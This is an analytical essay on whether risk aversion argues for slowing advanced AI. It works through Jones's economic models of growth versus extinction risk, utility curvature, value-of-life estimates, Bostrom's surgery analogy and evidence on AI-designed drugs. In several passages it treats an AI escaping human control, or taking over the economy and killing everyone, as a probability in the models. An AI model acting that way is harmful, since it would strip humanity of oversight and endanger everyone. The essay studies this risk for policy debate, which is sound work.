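# Does risk aversion favour slowing advanced AI that could cause extinction or prevent other catastrophes?

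## What is the choice, and what can a chooser be risk-averse about?

Advanced AI loosely means systems that would match or exceed people at most intellectual work, including scientific research. Some researchers expect such systems to speed up economic growth and medicine enormously, and many of them also see some chance that the systems would escape human control and kill everyone. Economists and philosophers treat the decision to build the technology, refuse it, or wait as a choice under risk. Risk aversion is, roughly, a preference for a sure thing over a gamble whose average payoff is as good or somewhat better. It does not by itself settle the choice in favour of slowing down, because refusing AI is also a gamble, and because people can be risk-averse about several quite different things.

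### Two risky paths

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Jones points out that the AI most able to transform living standards is also the AI most likely to threaten everyone. "Maybe those two things go together," he says in SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?* (2024). A system that outthinks human researchers can invent things faster than they can, and people may fail to control it for the same reason.

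A chooser should weigh the benefits of powerful AI against the chance of extinction if AI becomes powerful, rather than the overall chance. Suppose someone puts the overall chance of extinction from AI at 5%, thinks there is an even chance that AI will ever become powerful enough to matter, and sees no danger otherwise. If AI stays weak, it brings neither the benefits nor the danger, so the decision makes no difference. If it becomes powerful, the chance of extinction is 10%.

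Refusing advanced AI could also lead to deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) stresses that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, or some 62 million a year. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. It might also help governments to avoid wars and counter new bioweapons. Without it, he argues, people stay exposed to a background risk of catastrophe that seems likely to rise as other powerful technologies arrive. The daily deaths count against refusal only to the extent that AI would prevent them, and nobody has yet shown that it could reverse ageing. But even if AI brought only a modest medical benefit, refusing it would still mean a substantial loss of life.

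People who write about this choice tend to use one of two analogies. Critics of the AI companies often use Russian roulette. Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023), in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, argue that nobody can control a self-improving AI even in principle, and they compare building one to playing "with a live round in almost every chamber". The computer scientist Stuart Russell used the same analogy in February 2026, in The Straits Times' *AI ‘arms race’ risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, to accuse governments of neglecting their duty by letting private firms gamble with every human life. Someone who declines to play Russian roulette stays safe and gives up nothing of much value, so the analogy, taken at face value, implies that not building the AI is safe or close to it. Hunt and Yampolskiy more or less state this assumption when they write,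 "There's no hurry to develop superintelligence."

Bostrom thinks the analogy is wrong and compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass. Without the operation, the small daily risk of a fatal heart attack adds up, and the patient can expect to die within months. The operation carries a much larger risk of death on the day, but if it succeeds, the patient can expect many more years in better health.

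The surgery analogy fits an individual alive today better than it fits humanity. Every living person has the fatal condition, but humanity might last a very long time untreated because new people replace those who die. A surgical patient also agrees to the operation. The mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks that nobody should build superintelligence without the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's people. Russell's version of roulette raises a similar objection, because the people at risk are not the ones holding the gun.

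Few people who compare building AI to roulette want to give it up for good. Hunt and Yampolskiy call for a pause. Russell, in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* (2026), wants developers to have to demonstrate safety before they proceed, as makers of aircraft and medicines must. Bostrom's patient may also do well to wait if a more skilful surgeon is on the way. So the alternative to building now is often building later, and the drawback of waiting is whatever is lost in the meantime.

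### One-off dangers, standing dangers, and who counts

The operation endangers the patient once, while the heart disease does so every year it lasts. Similarly, the arrival of a technology can pose a one-off transition risk, while a lasting condition poses a state risk every year. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, traces the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which calls the one-off kind a "step risk", and to Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, which uses "transition risk". Waiting always adds to a state risk but not to a transition risk, which may shrink if safety research makes progress in the meantime. A hypothetical yearly extinction risk of 0.1% amounts to about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. Each person's risk of ordinary death accumulates in the same way. If advanced AI would end some of these state risks, launching it means taking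 one large risk to escape many small ones. The distinction is a little too simple for AI itself, because systems could stay dangerous for years after they arrive. Jones uses a yearly extinction risk in one model and a one-off risk in another.

How bad extinction is, compared with ordinary death, depends on who counts. Person-affecting evaluation counts only what happens to people who exist now. Impartial evaluation, which Bostrom calls "impersonal", counts all people equally, including those who would come into existence later. On the person-affecting view, extinction tomorrow would cut short the lives of roughly eight billion people, nearly all of whom will die within a century anyway. On the impartial view, extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, whereas ordinary mortality does not. The surgery analogy therefore fits the person-affecting view much better. Bostrom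 adopts that view for his paper and leaves the impartial one to future work. Häggström finds this startling in a philosopher known for his writing on future generations, and objects that the calculation leaves out Häggström's own concern for those generations. Their disagreement is separate from risk aversion, since bold and cautious choosers can each hold either view.

### Expected utility and the bend in the curve

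Expected utility theory is the usual way to make risk aversion exact. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. For each option, the chooser multiplies the number for each outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the products. The chooser then takes the option with the highest total.

Suppose a person can either spend $40,000 a year for certain or toss a fair coin and spend $80,000 a year on heads or $20,000 on tails. Someone whose utility rises in proportion to spending takes the coin, because its average payoff is $50,000. Someone with logarithmic utility is indifferent, because doubling their spending raises their utility by as much as halving it lowers it. A third person has utility −1/c, where c is annual spending in units of $40,000. The certain $40,000 gives this person a utility of −1, while the coin gives −½ on heads and −2 on tails, an average of −1.25. They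 therefore refuse the coin, which they value the same as a certain $32,000. All three agree about the odds and the payoffs and differ only in how quickly extra money loses its value for them, which is all that risk aversion means in expected utility theory.

The functions in the second and third cases belong to a family that economists call CRRA, for constant relative risk aversion:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), if γ is not 1

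u(c) = ū + ln c, if γ = 1

The curvature γ measures how fast extra consumption loses value. "Constant relative" means a person's attitude to a proportional gamble, such as one that would either double or halve their wealth, is the same however rich they are.

The constant ū does not affect the choice in the coin toss, because it adds the same amount to both options, but it matters when one outcome is death. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero, which is an arbitrary choice of scale. With γ = 2 and no constant, utility is −1/c, which is negative at every level of consumption, so every life would count as worse than death and extinction as an improvement. A large enough ū makes the utility of ordinary life positive.

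When γ is greater than 1, ū is also the upper limit on utility, because the consumption term is negative and shrinks towards zero as consumption grows. The table sets today's average American consumption at 1 and picks ū so that a year of life at that level is worth 6.

| Consumption (today = 1) | γ = 1, ū = 6 | γ = 2, ū = 7 | γ = 3, ū = 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.69 | 6.5 | 6.38 |
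| 10 | 8.30 | 6.9 | 6.495 |
| 1,000 | 12.91 | 6.999 | just under 6.5 |
| without limit | no ceiling | 7 | 6.5 |

With γ = 2, raising living standards from today's level without limit would add at most 1 to utility, while death would subtract 6. Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, but consumption would have to rise a thousandfold to add about 7.

Because of the constant, the formula gives a negative value to any life lived on less than about $5,700 a year if γ = 2, or about $11,000 if γ = 3. Very many people live on less than that and clearly want to go on living. The function is an approximation around the American average, so its results for the very poor should carry little weight.

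### What a year of life is worth

The 6 in the table comes from evidence about how people trade money against small risks of death. Jones defines the value of a year of life as

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) · c)

The numerator is the utility of living through the year, where being dead has a utility of zero. The term u′(c) is the marginal utility of consumption, which is the extra utility from one more dollar. Dividing by u′(c) converts utility into dollars, and dividing again by c converts dollars into years of consumption.

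The dollar figure is based on the value of a statistical life. If workers ask for an extra $1,000 to accept an additional 1-in-10,000 chance of dying on the job, 10,000 of them together receive $10 million for one expected death, so economists put the value of a statistical life at $10 million. Jones uses that round figure for a 40-year-old with perhaps 40 more years to live, or $250,000 per year of life. Average consumption per person is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

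The estimate is rough. Dividing by 40 gives every remaining year the same weight. If people discount later years at 3%, the same $10 million implies about $430,000 a year and a v near 11, which would make any gamble with life for money less attractive. The evidence also comes from tiny risks, and it fixes the utility function at only one level of consumption.

How v changes as consumption grows depends on γ. If an American's consumption doubles, v rises from 6 to 6.7 with logarithmic utility, to 13 with γ = 2, and to 25.5 with γ = 3. So people who agree on the price of a small risk today can disagree sharply about what that price should be once they are richer.

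### Four things to be averse about

People can be averse to risk in how long they live, as well as in consumption. Bostrom imagines a coin that doubles your remaining lifespan on heads and kills you at once on tails. Someone who valued every year of life equally would be indifferent, and would accept if offered a $10,000 bonus. Bostrom expects that few people would accept, even with the bonus. He models this by applying the CRRA formula to years of life, adjusted for quality and discounted over time, with a γ of 0.26, a typical value from health economics. He adds that functions of this kind usually fit people's answers about lifespan better than the main alternative, an exponential curve. If the formula is applied to years without adjusting for quality or discounting, a γ of 0.26 means that the coin is worth tossing only if the chance of heads is above about 60%.

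A chooser can also be averse to risk in humanity's total welfare. Jones notes that his planner, who adds up everyone's expected utility, is indifferent between 10% of people dying for certain and a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each person's chance of death is the same. Many people feel that the second is worse. One way to reflect this is to apply a concave function again, this time to total welfare, so that losing the last tenth of humanity counts for more than losing the first.

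A chooser can also be risk-averse in how they weigh probabilities, which expected utility theory doesn't allow. In the earlier toss for $80,000 or $20,000, someone might value money in strict proportion to its amount but treat a one-half chance of the better result as though it were one quarter. They would value the toss at $20,000 plus a quarter of the $60,000 difference, or $35,000, and would take the certain $40,000 instead. Decision theorists call models of this type rank-dependent utility, and they disagree about whether such a chooser is rational. A related attitude is dislike of unknown odds, which seems relevant to AI because nobody has a well-grounded figure for the chance of extinction. Neither Jones nor Bostrom models either attitude.

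Models of the AI decision differ mainly in which of these kinds of aversion they use. Jones puts all the curvature in consumption, so years of life and numbers of people add up linearly, apart from a discount on later years. Bostrom puts it in each person's length and quality of life. Both papers use the letter γ, but Bostrom's 0.26 can't be compared directly with Jones's 2 or 3, because the two numbers measure caution about different things.

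## How much extinction risk is faster economic growth worth?

Suppose advanced AI made people richer but did nothing else for them, such as lengthening their lives or protecting them from pandemics or war. Jones uses two models to work out how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for the extra money. In one, people decide how many years to run a dangerous AI before shutting it down. In the other, they either adopt the AI permanently or refuse it.

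### Running a dangerous AI for a limited time

In the running-time model, consumption per person grows at a rate g while the AI runs, and each year of running it carries a probability δ of killing everyone. After T years consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). Jones simplifies by having all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. Survivors then consume the higher amount every year for ever. Expected welfare is

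EU = e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT))

where N is the number of people and ρ is the discount rate. Both simply scale the total up or down, so neither affects the best choice of T.

Running the AI slightly longer adds g·u′(c)·c to the utility of each later year, through higher consumption, and takes away δ·u(c), through the extra chance that nobody is alive to enjoy it. The chooser should stop when the two are equal. Dividing both by δ·u′(c)·c turns this into a stopping rule for v(c), the value of a year of life:

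v(c*) = g/δ

where c* is the level of consumption at which to switch the AI off.

At 10% growth, one more year of AI adds $4,000 to the average American's $40,000 of consumption in every later year. If that year of AI also carries a 1% extinction risk, the expected loss is $2,400 for each later year, since a year of life is worth about $240,000. The gain is larger than the loss, so the AI is worth running for now. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption. They should stop the AI once a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because a 1% risk of losing it then cancels out the 10% gain in consumption.

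With γ = 2 and today's consumption set to 1, utility is 7 − 1/c. Marginal utility is 1/c², so u′(c)·c is 1/c and v(c) = 7c − 1. Setting v(c) equal to 10 gives c* = 11/7, or about 1.57. At 10% growth, consumption takes 4.5 years to rise by 57%, and an extinction risk of 1% a year adds up to 4% over that time.

With logarithmic utility, v(c) = 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 only when consumption has risen 55-fold (ln c = 4). That takes 40 years, during which the cumulative chance of extinction is 33%. For comparison, American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870.

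| γ | v(c) | Consumption when the AI stops (today = 1) | Years of AI | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln c | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

For someone with log utility, this gamble is only as good as a safe doubling of consumption, even though it offers a 55-fold increase. Utility rises from 6 to 10 if they survive, but the one-third chance of death lowers expected utility to 6.7. For someone with γ = 2, the best available gamble is worth about as much as a safe 9% rise in consumption.

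The log chooser stops at a 33% risk of extinction because another year of AI is no longer worthwhile at that point, but would accept more risk if the only options were no AI at all or AI for a fixed number of years. The log chooser would then prefer AI for any run shorter than about 95 years, by which time the chance of extinction is 61%. With γ = 2, the limit is about 10 years and a risk just under 10%.

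### Doubling the yearly risk

If δ is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth 6 years of consumption today, which is above that stopping point. In dollars, a year of AI still adds $4,000, but the extinction risk now costs $4,800. The best running time is therefore zero for every γ in the table, including the log case, where it was 40 years when δ was 1%.

The AI is worth starting only if the yearly extinction risk, δ, is below g/6, where g is the growth rate. With 10% growth, that limit is 1.67% a year. As long as γ is at least 1, it affects how long to run the AI but not whether to start it, because choosers with different values of γ agree on what a year of life is worth today. So in this model, someone who expects 10% growth and a yearly risk above 1.67% can decide against starting the AI without settling the debate about γ.

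Present consumption does affect whether to begin. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of 2.5 and would start if the yearly risk were below 4%. Someone who consumes twice the average would start only if it were below about 0.8%. According to SIEPR, Jones similarly says that poorer countries might tolerate more AI risk than rich ones if AI raised their living standards a lot.

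The log case is also odd in that a safer AI leads the chooser to run a larger total risk. If δ falls from 1% to 0.5%, the best running time rises from 40 years to 140 and the total chance of extinction from 33% to 50%. As δ gets closer to zero, the total approaches 63%. Growth stays attractive to the log chooser at every level of consumption, so the chooser runs a safer AI for long enough to more than offset the added safety. The result therefore depends on people caring about the difference between being a million times and a billion times richer than today, which is hard to believe.

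### Adopting AI for good

Jones's other model replaces the yearly danger with a one-time risk. If people adopt the AI, either everyone dies at once, with probability δ, or consumption grows faster forever. If they refuse it, consumption grows at 2% a year, roughly the American average over the past 150 years. The model adds up the utility of everyone alive in each year and discounts later years at an effective 2% a year, of which 1% is background mortality and 1% is impatience adjusted for new births.

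Adopting the AI is worthwhile if (1 − δ) × U(with AI) is greater than U(without AI), where U is total discounted welfare. The acceptable risk is therefore

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

With γ = 2, and with today's population and consumption both set at 1, adding up 7 − 1/c over all future years gives

U = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + g)

Without AI, g is 2% and U is 350 − 25 = 325. With 10% growth, U is 350 − 8.3 = 341.7. The ratio is 0.951, so the cutoff δ* is 4.9% for γ = 2. Jones also reports cutoffs of 35% for γ = 1.01, where utility is nearly logarithmic, and 1.9% for γ = 3. In slides from November 2025, Jones (2025) sums up the result for a γ of 2 or 3 as 2% or less. That fits γ = 3 but is less than half the paper's cutoff for γ = 2.

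The 10% growth rate is a deliberately generous assumption, so the table shows how the result changes under other assumptions. The rows for 10% and for infinite consumption are Jones's, and the other two come from putting different growth rates into his formula.

| Growth with AI | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 17% | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 30% a year | 63% | 6.3% | 2.3% |
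| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |

For someone whose utility is close to logarithmic (γ near 1), the acceptable extinction risk depends heavily on how fast AI makes the economy grow. For someone with γ = 2 or 3, it stays below 10% whatever the growth rate, so whether AI brings 10% or 30% growth would hardly affect the risk they would accept.

The 35% is close to the 33% from the running-time model only by coincidence. The 33% is the total risk that a chooser with log utility would pick when free to stop at any time, whereas the 35% is the highest risk worth accepting in a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

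### Infinite consumption

Some economists have considered a singularity, in which growth accelerates until consumption becomes infinite. Jones includes the extreme case in which this happens immediately. In that case, with γ = 2, the term 1/(0.02 + g) falls to zero and U reaches its maximum of 350. The acceptable risk is 1 − 325/350, or 1/14, the 7.1% in the table.

Jones's general formula splits this into two factors:

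δ* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v(c₀)) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g₀/r)

where g₀ is growth without AI and r is the effective discount rate. For γ = 2 this is 1/7 × 1/2. The 1/7 is the distance between utility today (6) and the ceiling (7), as a share of the ceiling. The 1/2 is there because ordinary 2% growth would close half of that gap anyway, once later years are discounted. So infinite wealth can improve the future by only about 7%, and it can't be worth a larger chance of losing the whole of it.

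This is also why infinite consumption is hardly better than 10% growth when γ is 2 or more. Jones told SIEPR that 10% annual growth would be about as good as a singularity. That is fair for γ = 2, where 10% growth provides 341.7 of a possible 350, but badly wrong near the log case, where the cutoff rises from 35% with 10% growth to 93% with infinite consumption.

When γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper bound, and infinite consumption brings infinite utility. Even a one-in-a-million chance of surviving to enjoy it has infinite expected value, which exceeds the finite value of refusing, so any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable. Few people would act on this result. Jones calls it unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer a γ above 1, but it might equally be a reason to distrust expected utility when the payoffs are infinite.

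With γ below 1, the same thing can happen at a finite growth rate. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare welfare with and without an AI takeover of the economy for values of γ including 0.7. At that value, with a 3% discount rate and growth of 10% or more, utility grows at least as fast as it is discounted, so total welfare is infinite and their planner accepts any risk short of certainty.

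A ceiling on utility isn't enough to make a chooser cautious, though. With γ = 1.01, the ceiling is 106, nearly 18 times the utility of life today, and the acceptable risk for infinite consumption is still 93%. Choosers are cautious at γ = 2 or 3 because the ceiling is very close to the utility Americans already have.

The ceiling could rise if people invent new things to buy. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024), a post that summarises and extends Jones's paper, credits this point to the economist Philip Trammell: someone with unlimited wealth today can live better than someone with unlimited wealth a thousand years ago, because they can buy things that didn't exist then. If AI brought infinite consumption and also raised the ceiling from 7 to 8, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 would rise from 7% to about 19%. Nobody knows whether new products would raise the ceiling,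 and we can't find out from wages and job risks, because that evidence comes from people choosing among today's goods.

### Growth without AI

In the running-time model, consumption stops growing when the AI stops running, so the choice is between dangerous growth and no growth. Houlden points out that some growth would continue without the AI, so he lets consumption grow at 2% a year whenever it isn't running. He also spreads the extinction risk over the years of use instead of imposing it all at once.

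With γ = 1.01, AI growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15, and the total extinction risk falls from about 31% to about 14%. With γ = 2 or 3, it becomes best never to start. The change matters much less when AI growth is very fast, because 2% is then small by comparison.

AI now adds only 8 percentage points of growth, so the benefit-to-risk ratio falls from 10 to 8. People who will get richer anyway also have a better future to lose and need extra consumption less. With γ = 2 and a discount rate of 5%, the counterpart of v(c) in Houlden's version starts at 8.8 instead of 6, already above the benefit-to-risk ratio of 8.

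Jones's one-off model already includes 2% growth without AI, and that growth has just as large an effect on the acceptable risk. At γ = 2, the acceptable risk is 4.9%, but without that growth it would be 12%. Someone who ignored ordinary growth would therefore accept more than twice as much risk as they should.

The 2% growth rate without AI is uncertain. Growiec and Prettner assume 1.75% and warn that it could be lower because of ageing populations and diminishing returns to research. If growth without AI were 1% instead of 2%, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 would rise from 4.9% to 7.3%. Expecting slower growth without AI is therefore a modest reason to accept more risk from AI.

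### Late benefits and early dangers

Both of Jones's models assume that faster growth begins immediately, which looks optimistic in light of his later work. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that "weak links", the tasks machines still can't do, will hold back growth until nearly all of them are automated. His slides for a May 2026 talk use the example of software, which makes up about 2% of GDP. Even an infinite amount of it would make people only about 2% richer, because everything else they need would be as scarce as before. He still expects that growth could eventually explode, but that this would happen slowly.

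AI could cause harm before full automation. Jones's example is a bad actor who uses an AI with superhuman software skills to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

He doesn't recalculate the acceptable risk, but the one-off model gives a rough estimate. If the extinction risk still comes at the start but growth stays at 2% for 20 years before jumping to 10%, the acceptable risk falls from 4.9% to about 2.3% with γ = 2, from 1.9% to 0.6% with γ = 3, and from 36% to 28% with exactly logarithmic utility. The delay lowers it proportionally more for cautious choosers because ordinary growth will have closed much of the gap to their utility ceiling before the benefits arrive. If the danger also came later, the acceptable risk would fall by less.

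### Invented numbers

These models can be criticised for relying on invented inputs. Jones calls his yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up". The one-off model doesn't need an assumed risk, because it gives a cutoff that readers can compare with their own estimate of the danger. But it still needs a growth rate with AI, a value of life and a γ. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) asks what use a model is if it depends on facts about the world after AI that nobody can know. harsimony answers that explicit models let people compare approaches and avoid those that are very sensitive to their inputs.

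The log results are very sensitive to the assumed risk. A yearly risk of 1% justifies 40 years of AI and a risk of 2% justifies none, and no one can currently tell those two risks apart. The results for a γ of 2 or 3 are steadier. Jones writes that his goal is "not to provide an exact answer" about when to stop, but to show the economic forces involved, and he told SIEPR that his results are neither predictive nor prescriptive. He also notes that he leaves out spending on safety and the option of waiting until the AI is less dangerous.

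Growiec and Prettner's results show that the value of life matters as much as γ. In their April 2026 revision, with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 45% with logarithmic utility, 0.28% with γ = 1.5 and about 0.001% with γ = 2. (The text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but its table has 0.0028, which is 0.28%.) These cutoffs look far stricter than Jones's, but most of the difference comes from the value placed on life rather than from growth, discounting or γ.

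Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at bare subsistence, the same as death. Their cutoffs imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence. That would put subsistence at around a dollar a year, so they may simply have entered consumption in dollars. With γ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million for an average American, compared with Jones's $250,000. With γ = 2, it is worth 47,000 years of consumption. If a year of life were worth 6 years of consumption and their other assumptions stayed the same, the cutoffs would be about 16% for γ = 1.5 and 8% for γ = 2.

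I think their near-zero cutoffs should therefore carry little weight as estimates of how much risk to accept. But they support the direction of Jones's finding, since the acceptable risk still falls steeply as γ rises. Growiec and Prettner also calculate how far away extinction would have to be for their planner to accept an AI takeover that was certain to cause it. With logarithmic utility, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, extinction would have to be at least 42 years away. With γ = 1.5, the minimum rises to 196 years.

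The conclusion that the world spends far too little on AI safety doesn't depend on an unusual value of life. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) uses the ordinary figure of $10 million for a statistical life. At that value, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the risk is spread over two decades, this could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases Jones models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if the welfare of future generations counts for nothing.

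Because extra consumption has little value, growth is a poor reason to risk extinction, and even a small reduction in that risk can justify giving up some consumption. In the one-off model with γ = 2 and the ordinary 2% growth path, permanently giving up 1% of consumption is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by as little as 0.08 percentage points.

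## Why does longer life raise the acceptable risk so much?

An AI that could raise growth to 10% a year might also cure diseases. When Jones adds that possibility to his one-off model, the acceptable risk of extinction is much higher than with faster growth alone, unless utility is close to logarithmic. He supposes that AI halves yearly mortality from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With 10% growth, the highest acceptable risk then rises from 4.9% to 29.0% for γ = 2 and from 1.9% to 26.5% for γ = 3.

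Longer life accounts for nearly all of the increase in acceptable risk. If AI halves mortality but growth stays at its ordinary 2%, Jones's formula gives cutoffs for acceptable risk of 25.8% for γ = 2 and 25.4% for γ = 3. Adding infinite consumption raises them to only 30.4% and 26.9%.

### The same units

Jones's explanation is that lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk. Extra consumption quickly loses its value, but an extra year of life adds the whole utility of that year, which is at least 6 on Jones's scale. Extinction takes away whole years too, so the gamble mainly trades years of life for years of life, and the curvature of utility in consumption has little effect on it.

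In the running-time model, if the AI brings a yearly extinction risk of δ and each person also has a yearly risk m of ordinary death, a person's chance of being alive after T years is e^(−(δ+m)T), which depends only on the sum of the two risks. An AI that added 0.3% a year of extinction risk but cut ordinary mortality from 1% to 0.5% would lower everyone's yearly risk of death from 1% to 0.8%. Jones's chooser would want this AI even if it brought no growth.

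Houlden builds a similar offset into the stopping rule. If the AI makes the population grow by n a year while it runs, for instance through better medicine, the chooser should stop when

v(c*) = g/(δ − n)

In the earlier case of 10% growth and a 2% yearly risk, the AI was not worth starting. An extra 0.5 percentage points of population growth would raise this ratio from 5 to 6.7, which is enough to make it worthwhile. If n is as large as δ, the chooser never has a reason to stop.

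The equivalence has an older basis in economics. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) points out that Blanchard's 1985 model derives exponential discounting of the future from individual mortality alone, and that Chichilnisky later derived the same form of discounting from extinction risk. The equivalence holds only for someone who considers extinction no worse than the individual deaths it involves.

### A floor of 25%

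Jones stops at γ = 3, but his formula also gives the cutoff for someone far more averse to consumption risk. The limit below is a derivation from that formula and does not appear in his paper. With today's consumption set to 1, total welfare is

U = (v + 1/(γ − 1))/r − (1/(γ − 1)) / (r + (γ − 1)g)

where v is 6 and r, the effective discount rate including mortality, is 2% without AI and 1.5% with it. As γ grows without limit, 1/(γ − 1) goes to zero and U approaches v/r. The cutoff therefore approaches

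δ* = 1 − (v/2%) / (v/1.5%) = 1 − 1.5%/2% = 25%

A chooser at this limit gains nothing from becoming richer, so every year of life is worth 6, whatever the growth rate. An endless stream of such years is worth 50 years today at an effective discount rate of 2%, and about 67 if longer life lowers the rate to 1.5%. A 75% chance of 67 years is about as good as a certain 50, so the chooser would accept a risk of up to about 25%. Houlden gets the same figure in a footnote, to explain why Jones's cutoffs for γ = 2 and 3 are close together just above it.

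So greater aversion to consumption risk can lower the cutoff from 29% to 25% but no further. The value of life also cancels out of the limit, so the cutoff depends much less on it than in the growth-only models. With γ = 2 and no change in mortality, raising v from 6 to 11 lowers the cutoff from 4.9% to 2.8%. With mortality halved, the same change lowers it only from 29.0% to 27.3%.

Other attitudes can lower the floor. Greater impatience lowers it to 12.5% when the discount rate before mortality is 3% instead of 1%. Placing a diminishing value on extra years of life, as Bostrom's chooser does, also lowers it. The floor also changes with the view of who counts. Jones's planner, for example, values lower mortality partly because it produces a larger population.

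The limit also assumes that survivors are never poorer than people are today. In Jones's formula with γ = 10, a 40% fall in consumption makes the utility of life negative. A very risk-averse person would therefore have good reason to fear an AI that cured diseases but left many people unable to earn a living.

### Would halving mortality double lifespans?

In Jones's model everyone faces the same risk of death at every age, so halving the risk doubles life expectancy. *The Paradox of Doom* calls Blanchard's version of this "perpetual youth" assumption elegant, "even if not fully realistic". In reality, an adult's risk of dying roughly doubles every eight years. Halving it at every age would give each person the risks of someone about eight years younger, which would add seven or eight years to a typical life, not the hundred years it adds in Jones's model.

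For a 40-year-old who expects 40 more years, discounts later years at 1% and gains nothing from extra consumption, seven or eight extra years of life would justify a risk of 12% to 14%. That is still large, but about half of Jones's lower bound.

Jones gives cures for cancer and heart disease as examples of what AI might do. Demographers estimate that eliminating all cancer would add only about three years to American life expectancy, because most of the people saved would be old and soon die of something else. A life expectancy of 200 would require treatments that slow or reverse ageing.

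### What AI has done for medicine so far

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, quoted in the blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicts that AI will fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease* reports his claim that life expectancy could also double to 150. He calls this "on trend", since life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 during the twentieth century. But much of that rise came from saving infants and children, and rich countries have few such deaths left to prevent, so the trend supports his claim less than it seems to.

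Other people in the industry have similar hopes. Demis Hassabis describes the mission of Isomorphic Labs, his drug-design company, as "Solve All Disease", according to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Solve All Disease?*. Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion of new funding in November, though its first programmes had not yet reached human trials. The funding shows that investors take the idea seriously, but it isn't evidence that the medicines will work.

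Clinical evidence for AI-designed drugs is still limited. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* reports that, as of October 2026, no drug discovered or designed by AI had full approval from the FDA, the US drug regulator. The closest is zasocitinib, on which Takeda expects an FDA decision in early 2027. Its inventors used physics simulations as well as machine learning, and their head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug". China's regulator has given conditional approval to Mprosevir, a Covid drug. According to Global Times' *China’s first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing*, it took three and a half years from the discovery of the candidate to the end of its trials. An AI model had cut a list of more than 100 molecules to nine within days.

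Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs, is a better test of AI's contribution, because AI chose both the protein to target and the molecule. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on a placebo. Insilico Medicine (2026), its developer, began a year-long Phase III trial in September, and the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years "under favorable conditions". The company also cites a study in which patients' "biological age", estimated from markers in the body, fell after treatment on six measures. A lower reading doesn't establish that anyone will live longer.

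Even if all of these drugs succeed, they will barely change overall death rates. Zasocitinib treats psoriasis, Mprosevir treats mild and moderate Covid, and the lung disease is rare.

### Better drugs and faster trials

Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* argues that Amodei conflates how often trials succeed with how quickly they run. Most AI work aims to raise the success rate, which has plenty of room to improve because about nine in ten drugs that enter trials fail. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports that 45% of drugs from AI-focused biotechnology firms advance from Phase II, compared with 29% across the industry, though the data are limited. If that advantage lasted and nothing else changed, about 15 of every 100 drugs that enter trials would succeed instead of ten.

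Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, notes that these drugs have done unusually well in Phase I but that the advantage might disappear in later testing. Verge Genomics' AI-identified treatment for the nerve disease ALS failed to get beyond an early trial.

The evidence that AI speeds up drug development is strongest for the stages before trials. Singh (2026), in *AI in drug discovery*, says that rentosertib went from a target to a candidate ready for preclinical testing in 18 months, instead of the usual three to four years. That saves about two years of a process that Bilodeau puts at up to 15. Singh concludes that AI can speed up early discovery but "has not yet solved the fundamental challenge of clinical success rates". This fits Jones's later argument about weak links, since human trials limit the gains from designing molecules faster.

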